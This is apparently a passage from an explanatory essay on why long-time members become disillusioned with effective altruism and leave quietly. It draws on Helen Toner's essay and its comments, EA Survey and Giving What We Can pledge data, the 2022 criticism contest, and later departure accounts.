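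A commenter objected that the proposal counted 80,000 Hours as part of the AI community even though its list of pressing problems was about as broad as that of Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found charities. The proposer, who was on the Charity Entrepreneurship team, replied that the list mattered less than where people ended up. If 80% of the charities that Charity Entrepreneurship launched were about animals, it would be an animal organisation whatever causes its website listed. An organisation's spending on outreach compared with exploring new causes might be another indication, though the proposer accepted that every organisation does some of both.

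Splitting by cause has a drawback, though. A contributor to *Community vs network* thought they would have been less likely to switch to a more important cause if they had been in a group devoted to a single one, perhaps because they would have heard fewer good arguments for the alternatives. Clear labels would avoid much of this problem. If the retreat's organisers had advertised it as a gathering for people already committed to AI safety, the student could still have heard the arguments but would have had a reason to discount the agreement there.

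### Taking advice to be independent

A newcomer who admitted to being in the infatuation phase agreed with Toner's argument but found her essay condescending. They felt like a child being given instructions about an ideology too complicated to explore alone, and suspected that only insiders had read the draft. They added that they were following her instructions by reporting that something felt subtly off. Toner was delighted that they had spoken up. She said that she hadn't really shown the draft to newcomers, even after adding advice for them, "so that's on me". The newcomer's vague unease had revealed a specific fault in how she prepared the essay, as she hopes half-formed doubts will, although this criticism was easy to accept. Another reader, who planned to share the essay's lessons with a local group, hadn't noticed the tone but promised to take the complaint into account.

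Another commenter found "a delicious irony" in EA's leaders urging people to build a life outside EA. Someone who makes outside friends because a leader recommended it is still following a leader. The movement had long advised its mostly young members on how to live, from giving away a tenth of their income to being more productive, and many of them looked to its leaders for this guidance. The commenter thought some members saw the leaders as gurus, but didn't accuse the leaders of acting that way.

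The advice can still work, because those friends will have their own opinions however the friendship began. Advice to doubt is easier to follow superficially. One commenter wanted Toner's essay to be required reading on EA's introductory fellowships, but students there could learn to repeat that EA makes mistakes without ever looking for any. The commenter who saw the irony preferred that leaders be more open about their own uncertainty, and said that knowing about that uncertainty had led to a healthier distance from EA.

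## How common is the pattern, and does the movement lose useful criticism?

Toner thought she knew very roughly 150 to 250 people in EA, and three to five of them, or about 1% to 3%, had inspired the essay. When a commenter calculated a similar figure, she said she would be nervous about concluding that the problem was rare. She had been talking to those three to five people a lot recently, so she might know others whose doubts had never come up. It also wasn't obvious whom to count, since people leave to different degrees and may recognise only parts of her description. After she published the essay, at least three more people with long histories in EA told her that it resonated with them. The reactions suggested that quite a lot of people were more like her, still somewhat involved but at a distance they struggled to explain. They might outnumber those who had left completely, though she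 pointed out that those who had left wouldn't be reading the Forum.

### Counting people who have gone

An example shows how much this can distort a survey. Suppose that 30 of a group's 100 members have serious doubts, and 20 of those 30 leave. A survey of the remaining 80 would find ten doubters, or 12.5%, although 30% of the original members had doubts. Departures can also make a group look happier. If doubters rate the community 4 out of 10 and everyone else rates it 8, the average rises from 6.8 to 7.5 after the departures, even though nobody has changed their rating.

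The best data on current members come from the EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Just over 2,000 people took part in 2024. On average they rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.11 out of 10, slightly below 7.26 in 2020. About 86% thought they would probably still be involved in three years, and about 5% thought it unlikely. The analysts warned that these answers came only from people who hadn't already dropped out. The answers about staying involved are also predictions, and someone in Toner's infatuation phase would presumably predict staying.

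Satisfaction varied considerably with when people joined, averaging 6.25 among those who got involved before 2010 and 7.55 among those who joined in 2024. The low score among early joiners is surprising if unhappy members tend to leave, because those who remain should then be unusually satisfied. People may become less satisfied the longer they stay, as Toner's account would suggest, or early joiners may have preferred EA as it used to be. A single survey can't separate these explanations. But early joiners weren't clearly less likely to expect to stay, so many of them seem to be less satisfied without planning to leave, which is roughly Toner's own position.

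The survey also offers some evidence on her claim that deep commitment raises the stakes. Among highly engaged respondents, 18% said EA had made their mental health worse, twice the share among the less engaged. But 40% of the highly engaged said it had improved, compared with 33% of the others. Deeper involvement seems to affect people more strongly, both for better and for worse, though those it harmed most may have left before the survey.

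Rethink Priorities ran an extra survey soon after FTX collapsed and found that satisfaction had fallen, though it was still positive overall. Its *Updates on community health survey results* reports average satisfaction of 6.77 in a further round, run from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024. One reader called this "damning with faint praise", because the respondents had chosen to belong to the community they were rating. The average was higher in the 2024 EA Survey, at 7.11. Some members probably regained confidence, but the average would also have risen if the least satisfied had left, and the surveys may have reached somewhat different people.

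### What happens to people who pledge

Giving What We Can's records have an advantage over these surveys, because they follow the same people over time. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that 59% of those who take its 10% Pledge record a donation in their first year. He fitted a curve to the later years:

P(t) = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^t

Here P(t) is the share of pledgers who record a donation t years after pledging. The curve levels off at about 28%, which represents a stable core of donors. The share above that level shrinks by 48% a year, so the total is 44% after one year, 36% after two and 29% after five. Whitfield had only ten years of data, so the stable core is an assumption about later years.

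Pledgers don't have to record their gifts, and some keep giving after they stop recording. When a Forum member charted the drop in reporting, two commenters said they had done this. To find out how typical they were, Whitfield surveyed pledgers who had recorded nothing for 2023. Of the 48 who answered, 20 said they had given nothing to highly effective charities that year. He then followed up with some of the people who hadn't answered, and all six who reported a figure had also given nothing. If those six were typical of everyone who hadn't answered, only about 40% of active pledgers gave to such charities in 2023. Six is a very small sample, although people who had kept their promise would presumably be more willing to say so than people who had broken it. The records can also overstate giving, because a monthly gift stayed in the database until the pledger cancelled the entry, even if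 they had stopped paying.

Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, found that pledgers drop out faster than the organisation had estimated, but that those who stay give more over time. It also found that people who take a temporary Trial Pledge before the 10% Pledge are much more likely to keep giving than the average 10% pledger. This fits Toner's view that established members should help newcomers take their time over major life changes. The trial itself may not make people more likely to keep giving, though, because those who dislike giving can discover this during the trial and never take the full pledge.

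Far more than 3% of pledgers stop giving, then, but that doesn't mean they are disillusioned. Most respondents to Whitfield's follow-up survey either intended to donate in future or said they lacked the income. Many pledgers were presumably never heavily involved in EA, and people can leave the community and keep giving. As a more direct test, one of Toner's commenters proposed finding people who used to post often on the Forum and checking by hand which of those who stopped had stayed in the movement. This would at least start with people who had put in a lot of effort, and a researcher could ask them why they stopped.

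### Do people leave without saying why?

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when a firm or organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. One of Toner's commenters applied the distinction to EA, saying that people's choice depends on how loyal they are and whether they expect complaining to work. Hirschman thought loyalty tended to delay exit and encourage voice. He also worried, much as Toner does, that the people who cared most about quality might leave first, and that the organisation would then lose the most useful complaints.

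The commenter suspected that EA's disillusioned members left instead of speaking up partly because they doubted that anyone would listen, as Toner had argued, but also thought that some didn't want to harm the project or look like bad actors. If so, loyalty can keep people quiet even after they have decided to leave. It would also explain why inviting criticism helps only a little, since a loyal person may worry more about what EA's opponents will do with a complaint than about how EA will receive it.

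The best testimony in the comments about why critics stay silent came from someone whom another commenter identified as Jess, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. She had been very involved in EA between about 2012 and 2014, and had been distancing herself for the last few years. She had many half-finished documents about why, but had never had the energy or clarity to post one and deal with the responses. An acquaintance offered to comment on drafts and asked whether the chance of winning $20,000 in a criticism contest might help. She replied that the contest "creates the wrong incentives for me", because she would feel obliged to produce a carefully argued and evidenced critique when she would rather describe her own experience. She added that she might feel more bitter about EA if she entered and won nothing.

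Jess fits Toner's description closely, but she hadn't been completely silent. She had already discussed her views privately with the acquaintance, and she offered to show him a recent draft. The commenter who left for two or three years and came back had also written an account in early 2020, but didn't publish it until Toner's essay prompted them to. In both cases some criticism reached someone, but too late or too privately for the movement as a whole to learn from it. Both were still reading the Forum in 2022, and people who had stopped reading it may have said even less.

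### What a prize could draw out

*Announcing a contest* offered $100,000 in prizes and set a deadline of 1 September 2022. People could enter by tagging a Forum post or filling in a form, and could also refer someone else's work. The judges received 341 submissions and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them. The largest prizes went to technical work: a pair of posts on how GiveWell models cost-effectiveness, a review of a well-known forecast of when transformative AI might arrive, and a new framework for population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will exist. One judge speculated that the more an entry questioned EA's foundations, the less likely it was to make clear recommendations, because doing either well takes a lot of work.

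But the judges also rewarded personal accounts. Tyler Alterman won $5,000 for describing how he came to judge everything in his life by its usefulness for doing good, and how he later stopped. The judges called it a clear account of how a highly involved person became disillusioned, though they found many of his recommendations vague. Toner's essay received an honourable mention, worth $1,000. The judges liked that it named a real and under-discussed phenomenon, but complained that large parts of it were vague and some of the ideas not very new. Anyone could refer a post, so Toner may not have entered it herself.

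These awards suggest that Jess was too pessimistic about how the judges would treat a subjective account. She couldn't have known this when she decided, though, and she would still have had to compete for a prize. The number of entries shows that plenty of people will criticise EA in public when invited, but not how many of them had left or were about to.

The movement can also lose criticism that people have voiced, and persuading disillusioned people to speak would not solve that problem. In one losing entry, a pseudonymous writer warned that relying on very rich donors such as Bankman-Fried gave EA a reason to adopt views that suited them, and that EA had failed to recognise this conflict of interest. One judge later listed the entry among the submissions worth reading. FTX collapsed a little over two months after the deadline. The writer hadn't predicted the collapse, but had identified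 a weakness that it made much harder to ignore.

### Is the criticism any good?

Toner assumes that people who leave after years in EA have unusually valuable things to say. One commenter was more pessimistic. The commenter agreed with EA that a small set of causes matters far more than the rest, which means that many people's talents and interests are less useful to the movement than they had supposed. That is unpleasant to hear, and it gives them a motive to find fault with the priorities, perhaps without realising it. The commenter expected people who leave to offer more useful criticism of the community itself, where they might notice social problems that its leaders had missed.

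The 2024 survey is consistent with this. Respondents who put a higher priority on AI risk or on building the EA movement tended to be more satisfied, while those who prioritised climate change more highly were, if anything, slightly less so. But people can be unhappy because the movement neglects a cause that does matter, and the analysts noted that some respondents may give more negative answers to every question. The commenter was also worried about motivated reasoning among people who stay, since someone whose skills suit the favoured causes has a reason to defend them.

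The suspicion fits Toner and Jess poorly. Both worked on AI policy, which is near the top of EA's priorities, so neither had an obvious need to explain away a low ranking. Toner had also done very well in AI policy, the field whose common assumptions she calls speculative.

Another commenter agreed that the average criticism from a disillusioned person was probably of low value, but thought there were enough such people that an efficient filter would find "gold in there". Suppose, again with made-up figures, that 10 of 200 criticisms are useful. A reader who recognises 80% of the useful ones and mistakenly keeps 10% of the others will keep 27, of which 8 are useful. Most of the 27 are still poor, but checking them carefully is much less work than checking all 200. The same commenter added that the most valuable people are usually the busiest, and that when they have had enough they leave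 without giving much feedback to filter.

In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a judge who read 170 entries reported dozens of new points, but said that most people made the same ones, some of which dated back to 2011. The judge saw several possible explanations, including that EA ignores its critics and that critics don't read one another. Repeated criticisms are useful to anyone trying to understand why people leave, even if they may waste a judge's time. If ten former members independently describe the same problem, the last nine accounts greatly strengthen the evidence that the problem is real, even though they add no new arguments. A contest that looks for originality will tend to undervalue these accounts.

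### Later accounts of doubt and departure

People who publish accounts of leaving haven't left silently, so we can't use their accounts to estimate how many others did. The accounts are more useful for checking whether people's reasons and experiences match Toner's three phases, or whether the movement changed while they were involved.

About ten anonymous members of the movement wrote *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words that appeared in early 2023. They had written most of it by the time FTX crashed, following discussions in the summer of 2022, and some of them had been worried since 2017. Most had reached their criticisms separately before discovering in conversation that others shared them. This resembles Toner's doubt phase, but instead of leaving, they still called themselves committed effective altruists and wrote to reform the movement.

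Their explanation for earlier silence differs from Toner's. Most of them depended on short-term grants or were living on savings while they applied for funding, and they believed that people who criticized EA publicly could lose jobs, money and access. They argued that EA welcomed "shallow" critiques, such as a proposal to rate some intervention 12% higher, but resisted "deep" ones that question its basic assumptions or prominent figures. They had seen funders say that they valued dissent, but doubted that applicants could rely on it. Writers who fear for their income need something other than encouragement, and pseudonyms or independent funding would help them more than they would help writers who are merely exhausted.

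A farewell post from 2024 is mostly about how the movement changed. Its writer had joined with excitement about concrete projects, then watched attention move to existential risk and later to speculative technologies and hypothetical beings. The writer argued that a movement "loses its soul" if it keeps accepting smaller probabilities in exchange for larger imagined benefits. The post shows infatuation and distancing, but the writer had never been very active on the Forum and doesn't describe having rebuilt a life around EA. They planned to keep donating and supporting effective projects without the label. An employee of Open Philanthropy replied that people can largely choose which EA they see by following charities and researchers whose work is concrete. Another reader said they saw very little about the far future in EA, just because of whom they followed. So part of the change may have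 been in what the writer was reading, although a newcomer can hardly be expected to know which parts of a movement to look for.

Elizabeth Van Nostrand was criticising EA well before she left. The 2022 judges gave her an honourable mention for arguing that EA offered vegans too little guidance on nutrition, and she already had a grant to test people for deficiencies. Despite this support, she quit EA in 2024. She discussed her reasons in a recorded conversation with Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who was staying, and each tried to win the other over. Because she kept speaking publicly after leaving, she is a counterexample to the last step of Toner's argument, though perhaps an unusual one, since she already had the habit of publishing her disagreements.

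In May 2026, hbesceli published a critique of the Centre for Effective Altruism, about two months after finishing a second period of work there. It describes EA as dying, in the sense of losing its vitality as a community and an intellectual project, not losing members. Many veterans now call themselves "EA-adjacent". None of the long-standing members hbesceli knew belonged to a local group, and only a handful were active on the Forum. This looks like Toner's distancing phase on a large scale, but hbesceli gives more weight to how the movement recruits. People who share EA's principles but not its usual conclusions feel less at home and get fewer opportunities, so they drift away. A drive for growth then makes the community more uniform, because it is easier to attract people who already agree. On this account, EA could lose dissenters even if they had never been infatuated with it.

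A commenter who had also been in EA for a long time disagreed. They thought the movement had gone through a fallow period after FTX and then recovered. They said veterans had stopped spending time on the Forum and in local groups but still worked on important problems, donated, and talked a lot with one another about how to do the most good. The commenter conceded that there was less open-ended exploration than before, and attributed this to a belief that advanced AI might arrive soon and leave little time for debate. If that is right, some people who stopped posting on the Forum are only busy, and counting them would overstate how many have faded away.
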